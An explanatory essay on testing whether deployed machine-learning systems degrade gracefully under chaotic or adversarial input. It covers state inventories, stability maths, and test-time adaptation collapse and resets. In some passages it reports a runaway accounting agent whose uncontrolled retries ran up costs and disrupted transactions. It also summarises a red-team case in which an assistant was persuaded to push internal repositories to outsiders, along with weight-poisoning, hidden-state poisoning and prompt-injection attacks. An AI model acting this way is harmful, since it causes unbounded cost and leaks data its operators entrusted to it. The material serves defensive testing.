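# Testing whether a deployed machine-learning system degrades gracefully under adversarial or chaotic input

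## What graceful degradation means in a deployed learned system

A system degrades gracefully when its loss of service is proportionate to the stress on it, is reversible, and does not breach the system's stated safety conditions. Engineers have long wanted this of hardware and conventional software, where components break. It is also needed in learned systems, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, such as an image classifier on a survey drone, a controller that steers a car, or an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling other software). In service, these systems receive inputs that their builders did not choose, including broken data and inputs from people who want the system to fail. An acceptance test for graceful degradation deliberately supplies such inputs and measures the system's response, so that whoever is responsible can decide whether to accept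 the system.

### The accounting agent

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The incident involved no attacker. A global financial-services provider was using an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent reportedly encountered a corrupted null value, an empty field where the ledger should have held data, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It then tried one correction after another in a loop, and every attempt triggered more paid requests to other software services (API calls). In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 of these requests and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions because it had write access to the internal billing databases.

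*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on Mandiant's findings, gives the same sum. Churchill wrote second-hand and runs a firm that operates its own agents, so the finer details may be unreliable. But the mechanism, a retry loop with nothing to end it, is ordinary.

This case illustrates the parts of a deployed system. The input is whatever reaches the system from outside while it runs, here the bad record and the error from the formatting tool. The model is the trained component that turns input into the next action. State is anything that persists from one input to the next. For an accounting agent, it includes the text of the task so far (its context), any queue of pending work and the databases it can write to. If the system keeps learning while deployed, state also includes the model's weights.

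The remaining parts are meant to limit damage. A runtime monitor watches the system and triggers a response when some condition holds. For instance, it might refuse the next call or stop the task after the same call has failed five times. The fallback is the simpler behaviour, system or person that then takes over; for a ledger, the obvious fallback is an accounts clerk. Nothing in Churchill's account suggests that a monitor stopped the loop. As a remedy, the account proposes a spending ceiling that the system checks before each call.

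A monitor needs a timely signal. InfoQ (2026) reports that on Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a model call within minutes, but the cost of the call reaches the billing data a day later. A monitor that read only billing data would detect a one-hour runaway long after it ended.

### Fault, error and failure

Testers need to distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines each one. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

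In this vocabulary, the null value was a fault external to the agent. It could do harm only because the agent already contained what Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets an external one take effect. The vulnerability was probably the lack of a rule for when to stop retrying. The error was the agent's state after the tool failed, with a task still open and a context that kept leading it to retry. The failures were the many paid calls and the disrupted transactions.

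The labels depend on where the tester draws the boundary of the system. If the ledger is part of the system, the null value stored there is already an error, and the fault is in whatever wrote it. Either choice is valid, but if the test plan leaves the boundary vague, people will argue afterwards about whose failure it was.

Many errors never become failures, because later data may overwrite the wrong value or the system may never read it. Avižienis and colleagues call an undetected error latent. Latent errors make watching outputs a weak test. An agent can give correct answers throughout an hour of bad input and still end up with a false entry in its memory that causes harm the following week.

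Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by the system's purpose rather than its written specification. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the specification was faulty. This fits Churchill's diagnosis that the accounting agent was under-specified, since nobody had told it what "too far" meant. Churchill also argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, which is fair for tests that imitate attackers but not for testing in general. A tester could recreate the reported conditions in an afternoon by blanking a field in a ledger record and making the formatting tool return errors, then count the calls that follow. This is fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose to observe the response.

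### Robustness, graceful degradation and resilience

A robust system maintains its performance under stress. A gracefully degrading system loses performance, but in a controlled way. A resilient system recovers its performance after the stress ends. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, so a test has to measure each separately.

Let $s$ be the stress intensity, say the share of tool calls that fail, and let $Q(s)$ be the share of tasks that the system completes correctly at that stress. The system is robust up to a stress $s^*$ if $Q(s)$ stays within a small tolerance of $Q(0)$ for every $s$ up to $s^*$. It degrades gracefully if the loss stays under a line,

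$$Q(0) - Q(s) \le c \cdot s,$$

for a constant $c$ that the tester fixed beforehand, if every safety condition also holds at each level of $s$, and if the loss is reversible. It is resilient if $Q$ returns to within the tolerance of $Q(0)$ in a stated time after $s$ drops to zero.

Suppose an agent completes 96% of its tasks under normal conditions, and then a fifth of its tool calls start to fail. If it still completes 95%, it is robust at that level of stress. If it completes 75%, passes the rest to a clerk and writes nothing false to the ledger, it has degraded gracefully for any $c$ of 1.05 or more. Now suppose the tools recover, but the agent keeps sending work to the clerk until somebody restarts it. It still degraded gracefully, because the loss was reversible, but its resilience was poor.

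Different branches of engineering use "graceful degradation" to mean different things. In cars, according to *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023), it means stopping the less important applications so that the more important ones keep working. For neural networks, *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) applies it to low sensitivity to faults in place of complete failure, and warns against confusing fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs. If a network still works after losing some of its connections, it has tolerated internal damage, but that is no evidence about how it handles a corrupted sensor reading.

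In machine learning, *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) interprets the term as optimising the drop in performance as data moves further from what the model saw in training. That may be enough for an image classifier, but it is too weak for a system that takes actions and has memory, because accuracy can fall smoothly while the system writes bad entries into a database. The conditions on safety and reversibility are meant to exclude such a case.

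### Adversarial and chaotic input

Adversarial input is input that someone chooses in order to make the system fail. Chaotic input is disordered input without that intent, such as bursts of traffic, missing values, tool errors and contradictory messages. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious from nonmalicious faults by whether someone intended harm, rather than by whether the act was deliberate. For example, an operator who knowingly breaks a procedure to get through an unforeseen situation introduces a deliberate but nonmalicious fault.

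The accounting agent's input was chaotic, but Pogorelec also describes a Mandiant security test in which the input was adversarial. The testers persuaded an AI assistant that managed a company's code that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site on the company's list of approved domains. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account. A monitor that counted retries or tool errors would have stopped the accounting agent early, but it probably would not have flagged the code assistant.

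Intent also changes what a test result means. A tester can sample chaotic inputs from a live system's logs in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so the failure rate on that sample estimates the failure rate in service. Testers can't make the same estimate for adversarial inputs, because attackers look for the worst input and revise it once they have seen the defence. The same null value could be chaotic or adversarial, depending on whether a bug or an intruder put it in the ledger. The system cannot tell which, so its response should be safe in both cases.

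In the study of dynamical systems, "chaotic" also has a technical sense, which describes a system rather than its input. A chaotic system follows fixed rules without randomness, yet two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially fast. A small gap $\delta_0$ grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ (the largest Lyapunov exponent) is positive. The states themselves stay within bounds, so the gap stops growing this way once it is about as wide as the system's range allows. A recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activations back into itself, can be chaotic even on clean input. A wide gap between two test runs therefore does not prove that any state is growing without bound.

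### Acceptable and unacceptable outcomes

Under sustained bad input, a deployed system can end up in one of seven conditions. Four are acceptable forms of degradation, provided the designer chose them in advance, and three are not.

| Outcome | What the system does while the bad input continues | How it would look in an accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (acceptable) | Takes fewer actions in a given time | One retry a minute instead of four a second |
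| Damp (acceptable) | Makes each action smaller or less consequential | Drafts corrections but does not write them to the ledger |
| Hand over (acceptable) | Passes the task to the fallback | A clerk receives the record with the tool's error message |
| Halt (acceptable) | Stops acting and signals that it has stopped | The task ends after the third failed attempt, marked unfinished |
| Diverge (unacceptable) | Lets an error, an action or resource use grow without a bound | Paid calls continue for as long as the record stays broken |
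| Corrupt state (unacceptable) | Makes a wrong change that outlasts the input | A false "correction" remains after someone repairs the record |
| Give bad answers that look normal (unacceptable) | Delivers wrong output without any warning | The books balance on a wrong figure, marked complete |

The acceptable outcomes are still failures, or at least partial failures, as Avižienis and colleagues use the term, because the user gets less than correct service. These outcomes are tolerable because somebody planned for them. Avižienis and colleagues describe degraded modes that a specification can name in advance, such as slow, limited or emergency service, and they call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in the ways its specification allows and only to an acceptable extent. Whether halting is safe depends on the setting. An accounting agent can stop at any moment, but a car in moving traffic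 has to keep steering, so automotive engineers look to graceful degradation to keep a vehicle operating after a fault.

A failure's severity depends on the value of the service. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Repairing one ledger record is worth perhaps a few minutes of a clerk's time, so a $50,000 bill is catastrophic by this definition, even though nobody was hurt and the company presumably paid it without much trouble.

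Divergence leaves a record of calls and charges, but bad answers that look normal are harder to find, and learned systems are prone to them. Dymond argues that the problem is less that models make errors on unfamiliar data than that they often make them with high confidence. In the one game it lost to a world champion, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo estimated that it was very likely to win until a pivotal move changed the game. Dymond discusses a measure called the E99 error, which is the error rate among classifications to which the model assigns 99% certainty. If the model's confidence were accurate, E99 would be about 1%. If E99 is much higher on disordered input, the model's confidence cannot be relied on to reveal bad answers.

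Dymond also gives examples of better behaviour. A drone surveying a disaster area might report low confidence and recommend that a person catalogue the scene, which is a handover. Or it might report only that an area is flooded, without naming the type of land underneath, which is a damped answer. Dymond also describes "active" approaches, in which the system updates or retrains its model when it encounters unfamiliar data. These can restore accuracy, but they also let the input change the weights, so hostile input can cause state corruption.

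### How an acceptance test differs from a benchmark

NASA defines acceptance testing as formal testing to determine whether a software system satisfies its acceptance criteria, so that the customer can decide whether to accept it. IEEE's *Acceptance Testing* adds that the system has to perform its function under the conditions it will face in service. An acceptance criterion is a condition with numbers, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes such criteria as business requirements written as measurable assertions. For example, the requirement "The agent must not run away" could become the criterion "The agent makes at most 20 paid calls on any one record."

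*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) defines benchmarks as curated task sets with expected outputs for systematic evaluation. Running a benchmark produces a score, which is useful for comparing systems. An acceptance test also specifies what decision follows from the score, and its threshold is set before anyone has seen the result. Otherwise, people who have already built a system and measured it at 91% will find reasons why 90% is enough. A benchmark can supply the tasks for an acceptance test once someone has added the threshold and the decision.

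Among the case-study teams in *Measuring Agents in Production*, 75% evaluated their agents without benchmark sets and relied on A/B testing, user feedback and production monitoring. These methods detect runaway behaviour only after it occurs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks for release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of what it can do, but says this stage has fewer established technical practices than others. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments, likewise says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

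Some recent proposals do end in a decision. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated scenarios, rejects one that passes fewer than 80%, and sends anything in between to an authorised person for review. A software gate enforces the rule by blocking rejected agents from production. *AgentAssay* (2026) also has three possible decisions, and it sends a result to manual review if the evidence is inconclusive or if the tests covered too little of the agent's behaviour.

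A single pass rate is a poor criterion for graceful degradation because good performance on easy cases can offset a disaster on a rare one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends first setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then optimising usefulness, speed and cost within those caps. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) likewise requires a 100% pass rate on safety rules and a lower one, for example 95%, on ordinary behaviour. It counts a case as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of three to five repeated trials. Suppose that an accounting agent handles 97 of 100 test scenarios but enters an endless loop of paid calls in the other three. A 95% threshold alone would approve the agent, but a separate safety requirement would reject it, provided that someone had defined an endless loop as a safety violation beforehand.

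## Finding the state and feedback loops that input can disturb

Bad input can do lasting harm only through something that persists after the input is gone. The tester therefore starts designing the test by listing everything in the system that carries over from one input to the next. For each item, the tester asks who can write to it, whether it can grow, and how to reset it.

Write access is often indirect. For example, if a classifier updates its weights from the images a camera sends it, someone can change those weights by holding a picture up to the camera.

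### The state inventory

The table gives typical entries for an image classifier that adapts while running, a vehicle controller built on a recurrent network, and an agent that calls tools.

| System | State | Who can write to it | Can it grow? | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting classifier | Adapted weights | Anyone whose image enters a batch | Yes, with every update | Reload the original weights |
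| Adapting classifier | The optimiser's running averages of past updates | The same people, through the updates | Only as far as recent updates do | Clear them together with the weights |
| Adapting classifier | A monitor's running average of predictions | The same people, through the predictions | No, but it can drift | Restart it from a fixed value |
| Recurrent controller | Hidden activations | Anyone who can affect the sensors | Depends on the network | Set them to a known value at a safe moment |
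| Recurrent controller | Accumulated steering error | Anyone who can affect the sensors | Yes, while the error lasts | Cap it, or set it to zero |
| Recurrent controller | Position and speed of the vehicle | The controller, the road, the wind | Yes | None: the controller has to steer back |
| Tool-using agent | Context | Users, tools, any document it reads | Up to the model's limit | Start a new session |
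| Tool-using agent | Queue of pending work | Users, other programs, the agent | Yes | Cancel or finish the tasks |
| Tool-using agent | Long-term memory and outside records | The agent, other programs, staff | Yes | Restore a backup |

The last column often reveals a gap in the design. Restarting the accounting agent would have cleared its context but left the ledger unchanged. If operators restore a classifier's weights but not the optimiser's averages, part of the disturbance carries over into the next update.

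A tester can check whether the list is complete by comparing a fresh copy of the system with one that has processed a long stream of input. The tester switches off any randomness, resets every listed item in the used copy, and sends both copies the same input. If their answers differ, some state is missing from the list.

The tester then looks for feedback loops by drawing an arrow from each output to the state it can change, and from each item of state to the outputs that depend on it. Any closed path is a loop. In the accounting agent, a failed call put an error message into the context, which led to another call. In a car, steering changes the position, which changes the camera image, which changes the steering. Loops are normal, and a controller can't work without one, so the tester checks whether a disturbance shrinks or grows on each trip round.

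### When state stays bounded

Let $x(t)$ be the state after $t$ inputs and $u(t)$ the next input. The system is then a rule $f$ that computes the next state from the two:

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).$$

Control engineers call such a system input-to-state stable if, for every starting state and every bounded sequence of inputs,

$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|, t) + \gamma\left(\max_{s<t} |u(s)|\right).$$

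The term $\beta$ depends on the starting state and falls to zero as $t$ grows. The term $\gamma$ is zero without input and rises with the largest input so far. Bounded input therefore keeps the state bounded, and the effect of the starting state fades. The $\gamma$ term relates the size of the disturbance in the state to the size of the input, just as the line $c \cdot s$ relates loss of service to stress in the definition of graceful degradation.

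The simplest case has a single number as its state:

$$x(t+1) = a \cdot x(t) + u(t), \quad |u(t)| \le 1, \quad x(0) = 0.$$

The worst input is a constant 1, which gives $x(t) = (1 - a^t)/(1 - a)$ for any positive $a$ other than 1. With $a = 0.9$, each step removes a tenth of the accumulated value, so $x$ approaches 10 but never reaches it. If $a$ is 1.02 instead, each step adds 2% to the accumulated value, and $x$ reaches about 2,570 after 200 steps. After only ten steps, however, $x$ is 6.5 in the first system and 10.9 in the second, so a tester who stopped there would have little reason to accept one and reject the other.

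The effect of the starting state also depends on $a$. If $x(0)$ is 100 and no input follows, 50 steps reduce the state to 0.5 when $a = 0.9$ and raise it to about 270 when $a = 1.02$. At exactly $a = 1$, the state is a running total of the input. It grows only linearly, but without bound, so a queue or a log without a limit fails the definition.

If two copies of this system start a distance $\delta_0$ apart and receive the same input, they are $\delta_0 |a|^t$ apart after $t$ steps. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore $\lambda = \ln |a|$, about −0.105 for $a = 0.9$ and +0.020 for $a = 1.02$. The system with $a = 1.02$ has a positive exponent but is not chaotic in the technical sense, because its state is unbounded. Many recurrent networks pass each activation through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, so their hidden state cannot diverge, even if small differences in it grow quickly.

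A controller of this kind would pass any test for runaway state, but its steering could still depend on a tiny difference in sensor readings from long before. So the tester should measure the gap between runs as well as the size of the state, by giving two copies the same input from slightly different starting states. While the gap is small, its growth exponent is $\lambda \approx \frac{1}{t} \ln(\delta(t)/\delta_0)$, where $\delta_0$ is the starting gap and $\delta(t)$ is the gap after $t$ steps. A gap that grows from one millionth to one thousandth in 100 steps implies an exponent of about 0.07. This check is still needed for a system with input-to-state stability, because two runs under the same non-zero input can both stay within the bound without converging.

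For a trained network, $f$ is usually too complicated for a proof, and test runs give evidence only about the inputs and stream lengths the tester tried.

### How test-time adaptation accumulates errors

Test-time adaptation is the clearest example of a learned system with a dangerous loop. A classifier that engineers trained on clear photographs does badly on fog or sensor noise. Test-time adaptation adjusts it during service, using the incoming images and no correct labels. Most methods change the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. One change is to recompute the mean and variance in these layers from the current batch of images. Tent, the method on which many later ones build, also updates the learned scale and shift in the same layers so as to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

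$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has all of it.

Suppose a model gives a foggy picture of a cat 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat", an entropy of 0.67. The update moves the prediction towards 100% "dog", because that is the nearest way to lower the entropy. It uses no label, so it does not depend on whether "dog" is correct. The scale and shift apply to every image, so the same update also pushes predictions for other foggy animals towards "dog". The next batch then contains more confident "dog" predictions, which push the weights further in the same direction. The loop can end with the model predicting "dog" for every image with 100% confidence, which gives an entropy of zero, the best possible value of the objective.

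Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) observed this narrowing directly in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. They tested ETA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images, on a difficult stream in which all classes were equally common, and followed ten of the classes. ETA's predictions were varied at first, then abruptly lost that variety, and in the end it assigned no image to any of the ten.

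To see how adaptation holds up over long periods, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. They kept the difficulty constant by choosing corruptions on which an unadapted model scored about 34%, 17% or 2%. They call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted one. These are some of their mean accuracies, in per cent:

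| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation statistics recomputed for each batch | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| CoTTA (teacher and student models, with a few weights restored at each step) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| RDumb (ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The method in the second row is a control. It recomputes the statistics for each batch, carries nothing over to the next, and never collapsed. Tent also recomputes them but adds an update that persists. Its accuracy on the easy stream fell from 42.6% to 3.9%, so the persistent state accounts for the damage.

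Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes the weights grow over time, both in a small theoretical model and in a real run. But the weights blew up only after accuracy had collapsed, so an alarm on their size would have come too late to warn of the collapse.

Many methods try to stabilise the loop with a second copy of the model. This copy, the teacher, supplies the labels from which the adapting copy, the student, learns. The teacher's weights $\theta^T$ are a slow moving average of the student's weights $\theta^S$:

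$$\theta^T_n = \beta \, \theta^T_{n-1} + (1 - \beta) \, \theta^S_n,$$

with $\beta$ usually 0.999. Taken alone, this is the scalar system with $a = 0.999$, which is stable. But the student's weights depend on the teacher's labels, so the average sits inside a larger loop. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each student update into the step that correct labels would have produced and an error from the teacher's wrong labels. The teacher absorbs the student's accumulated errors, its labels get worse, and the next error is larger. Meanwhile, the share of the original weights in the average shrinks as $\beta^n$. After 5,000 steps, it is below 1%.

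In their experiments, four teacher-student methods ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 long runs. Freezing the teacher at its original weights ($\beta = 1$) removes the feedback loop. With one simple training objective, on a set of corrupted images repeated 20 times, accuracy was 31.3% with the frozen teacher, 7.9% with the moving-average teacher and 18.0% without adaptation. But freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy on the same repeated images from 52.8% to 35.4%. A slower teacher, with $\beta = 0.9999$, also beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell below it by the hundredth, so the ranking of designs can depend on how long the test runs.

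### What resets achieve

Resetting the model is one way to deal with accumulated error, and it is easy for an adapting classifier because the original weights are always available. RDumb restores all of them after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, whatever the model is doing, so no error can build on itself for more than 1,000 batches.

This crude schedule works because the model adapts faster than it degrades. Press and colleagues found that ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaks after about 12,500 images (about 200 steps) and then falls more slowly than it rose. The exact reset interval matters little unless it is very short. On separate tuning data, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but 42.1% with one every 125.

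A reset has to cover enough of the state at once. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the student's weights at every step, so each weight returns to its original value once per 1,000 steps on average, the same rate as in RDumb, but CoTTA still collapsed on all three streams. The likely reason is that the other 99.9% of the student's weights and the whole teacher still carry the old errors at each step, though the two methods differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

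A fixed schedule resets the model whether or not it needs it. Accuracy drops just after each reset, and a reset can come long before or after problems start. Lim and colleagues instead trigger a reset when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. At each step they average the model's raw scores over the batch, convert the average into probabilities, and calculate how concentrated these are. If the result exceeds its own running average, the system restores the layers nearest the output, because corruption from wrong labels tends to start there. It restores more layers when the excess is larger. A further term in the training objective pulls important weights back towards values learned earlier.

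The researchers added this scheme to ROID, an adaptation method that already mixes some of the original weights back in. On the hard streams, accuracy was 12.5% with no resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with adaptive, selective resets. On the easy streams, the figures were 49.9%, 49.7% and 51.4%, so the timing of resets matters mostly under heavy stress. On a single hard-stream test sequence, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.2% when they replaced adaptive timing with a fixed interval, and to 16.0% when they replaced selective resets with full ones. Keeping the undamaged layers seems to help at least as much as good timing.

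Real conditions rarely change on a timetable, so the researchers also varied how long each corruption lasted. On a hard stream, periodic resets then lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while the adaptive scheme reached 21.6%. Accuracy rose when the researchers lowered the threshold, which triggered more unnecessary resets. This benefit from false alarms would not carry over to a car that stops in traffic by mistake.

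*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions or their distribution over classes changes suddenly. Over nine medium-difficulty streams of a million images each, the best version averaged 44.2%, against 41.6% for RDumb. About three-quarters of the gain came from the streams where the corruption changed fastest. Partial resets, which blend old and current weights throughout the network, averaged no better than RDumb. This does not contradict the result for selective resets, which restore some layers fully and leave others alone.

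None of these results would satisfy most customers. A classifier can avoid collapse and still label only 22% of images correctly. Averages also hide the dip in accuracy after each reset, so a tester should record accuracy in the batches that follow one. The trigger also adds state of its own, a running average of the model's recent behaviour, and a slow enough drift could raise the threshold along with the signal it is meant to detect.

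### Why a short stream can look stable

Not every study finds collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent and two related methods on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of small images in ten classes with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. In one experiment, they ran 256 batches covering six kinds of corruption at the highest severity, without any reset, and saw no collapse. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions.

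Sójka and colleagues also ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with the same network family, optimiser and learning rate. Its accuracy averaged 77.8% over one pass through all 15 corruptions, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted model. Over 20 passes, its accuracy averaged 20.1%, which means it averaged about 17% over the last 19, compared with 10% for guessing.

The length of the stream probably explains the difference, since both experiments used the maximum severity. In batches of 64, one pass takes about 2,350 updates and twenty passes take about 47,000. Guha Majumdar and Saha's stream of 256 batches covers about a ninth of one pass, or half a per cent of twenty. They limit their conclusion to that length and list longer streams as untested, so the two results are compatible. Their result does not show that Tent is stable in service.

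The results also suggest that Tent's persistent updates were already doing more harm than good by the end of the first continuous pass, while accuracy was still more than 20 points above the unadapted model's. In that pass, run by Sójka and colleagues, Tent scored 77.8%, behind the 79.2% from recomputing the statistics alone. In the main experiment by Guha Majumdar and Saha, where each corruption started from a fresh copy of the model, Tent was ahead at the highest severity, with 81.4% against 79.6%. The comparison is rough because Sójka and colleagues used smaller batches, which means more updates for the same number of images. A tester who compares the system only with the unadapted model would miss this harm, so the better comparison is with a version that keeps no state between batches.

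Severity matters in other ways. ETA stayed above the unadapted model on the easy streams built by Press and colleagues but collapsed on the medium ones. The more often the model is wrong at the start, the more error each update feeds back. But the highest severity level represents different amounts of stress on different benchmarks. The unadapted model is right more than half the time at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, but only 1.5% of the time on the hard streams. The unadapted model's accuracy is a more comparable measure of stress than a benchmark's own severity level.

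When input is only mildly corrupted, adaptation can cause a different kind of harm that is small and immediate. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that each method scored below the unadapted model in 6 or 7 of 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. The largest loss they report for Tent at the mildest brightness change is 1.1 points. An acceptance test needs mild input as well as harsh input to detect this.

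The inventory sets a minimum length for the test stream. If the system resets fully every 1,000 steps, a test that spans several resets covers the longest period over which errors can accumulate in service. If it never resets, the test should last as long as the planned deployment, or the designer should add a reset.

### Attacks on adapted weights

The accumulated errors so far came from chaotic input. An attacker can use the same route on purpose, and much faster.

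An ordinary classifier labels each image separately. With test-time adaptation, every image in a batch affects the predictions for the others, through the shared normalisation statistics and the weight update. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to measure what an attacker could gain from this. With 5% of a batch malicious, they made the model give a target image a chosen wrong label in more than 92% of attempts on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. The attacker did not alter the target image. The test conditions favoured the attacker, however, who knew the model's current weights and could read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

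*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes an attacker with less knowledge. The attacker has the original model, perhaps from a public download, but does not know the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. The attack makes the system mislabel only images that carry a particular visual mark, and it works when the attacker's images and the marked ones are in the same batch. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded in 79% to 96% of cases, depending on the mark and the adaptation method.

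The tested defences did not work well. Filters that discard images with uncertain predictions failed because the malicious images produced very confident ones. Replacing the batch averages with medians left the attack's success rate at about 80%. A moving average of the weights cut it to about 13%, but a simple change to the attacker's images, which required no knowledge of the defence, raised it to about 41%.

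The more worrying result for a tester is that the overall distribution of predicted labels hardly changed. A monitor that checks whether predictions are concentrated in a few classes, like the trigger for adaptive resets, would probably miss this attack. Detecting collapse and detecting this attack are therefore separate requirements, and each needs its own evidence.

These attacks also show that an inventory of state can miss ways for one user to affect another. Normalisation statistics recomputed for every batch do not persist, so they are not state, but one customer's images can still change another's results through them. The tester should therefore also list anything that several users share within a single step. Processing each customer's images in separate batches, with a separate copy of the adapted weights, would remove the sharing that both attacks depend on, but would be slower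 and use more memory.

### Attacks on hidden state

Hidden activations can be open to attack even when the weights never change. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, can look back at every earlier word in its context. A state-space model such as Mamba instead compresses what it has read into a hidden state of fixed size and updates that state with each token (a word or part of a word):

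$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ represents the new token. This is the scalar system on a larger scale, with one important difference: $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input. Whoever supplies the text influences how much of the old state survives.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this with a short phrase. If every token in the phrase makes $A_t$ small, the old state decays geometrically, so six tokens that each keep a tenth of it leave one millionth. The hidden state stays bounded throughout, and the effect of the starting point fades, as input-to-state stability requires, but here the starting point is the document the user wanted the model to read. The designer therefore has to decide whether the content of each item in the inventory should fade or last. For example,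 a sensor glitch should disappear from a controller's state within seconds, but an agent must retain an instruction about which records it may not change.

To measure the effect, Le Mercier and colleagues gave models a research abstract, then a disruptive phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 0.24 without a disruptive phrase and on average 62% less with one. The change in plain accuracy is modest. Mamba answered about 62% of the questions correctly without a phrase, and five of the seven phrases lowered that by 5 to 8 percentage points. The other two had no statistically significant effect.

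A Transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, did not get worse, but it was already close to guessing without the phrases, so its score could not fall much. SmolLM3, a Transformer of similar size, is a more convincing comparison because it scored 1.0 without the phrases and never fell below 0.98 with them. However, SmolLM3 had extra training to follow instructions, which Mamba lacked, so that training may also explain some of the difference. The equation for the hidden state supports the explanation that the network's design is the main cause.

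Overwriting the state did not always cause failure. An automated search found strings that almost completely replaced the first layer's hidden state, but most of them damaged the answers less than ordinary phrases did. The size of the signals in a group of middle layers predicted the drop in score much better than the change in the first layer did. In fault-and-failure terminology, a changed first layer is an error that may remain latent, so a test has to check the answers as well as the state.

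Results are less clear for mixed models, which combine state-space and Transformer layers. Jamba, a mixed model with 52 billion parameters, scored at least 0.99 on the same questions with or without the seven phrases. In a separate test of prompt injection, where an attacker adds text to the input to replace the user's task with another, similar phrases raised the attacker's success rate against Jamba from 49% to 74%. The same phrases raised it from 40% to 51% for a Transformer with 8 billion parameters and lowered it from 27% to 17% for one with 70 billion. A recall test alone is therefore not enough to clear a mixed model for use where strangers can add text to its context.

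## Choosing whether the system should slow, damp, hand over or halt

Once the tester has listed the state that bad input can disturb, the designer has to choose how the system should respond to a disturbance. In rising order of severity, it can slow down, take smaller actions, hand the task to something simpler, halt, or reset itself. Most designs combine several of these responses so that mild trouble reduces service only slightly. Any response can do harm if it triggers at the wrong moment, so the acceptance test has to examine the response as well as the fault that triggers it.

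### Slowing

Slowing the system limits how much damage a fault can do before someone notices. The simplest method is a rate limit. A limit of one call a minute would have cut the accounting agent's 15,000 calls to fewer than 60. Increasing the wait between retries reduces the number of calls further, though it doesn't end the loop. If the agent waits one second after the first failure and doubles the wait after each further one, it makes 12 calls in the first hour and one in the second.

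When work arrives faster than a system can handle it, the system needs a bounded queue. Suppose requests arrive at 12 a second and the system handles 10. After an hour, 7,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes. With the queue capped at 100, no accepted request waits more than 10 seconds, but the system turns away one request in six. If it turns away the newest arrivals, it could reject an operator's command to stop, so such commands need a separate channel.

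Slowing can also let the system gather more information. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may let the vision system recognise the object.

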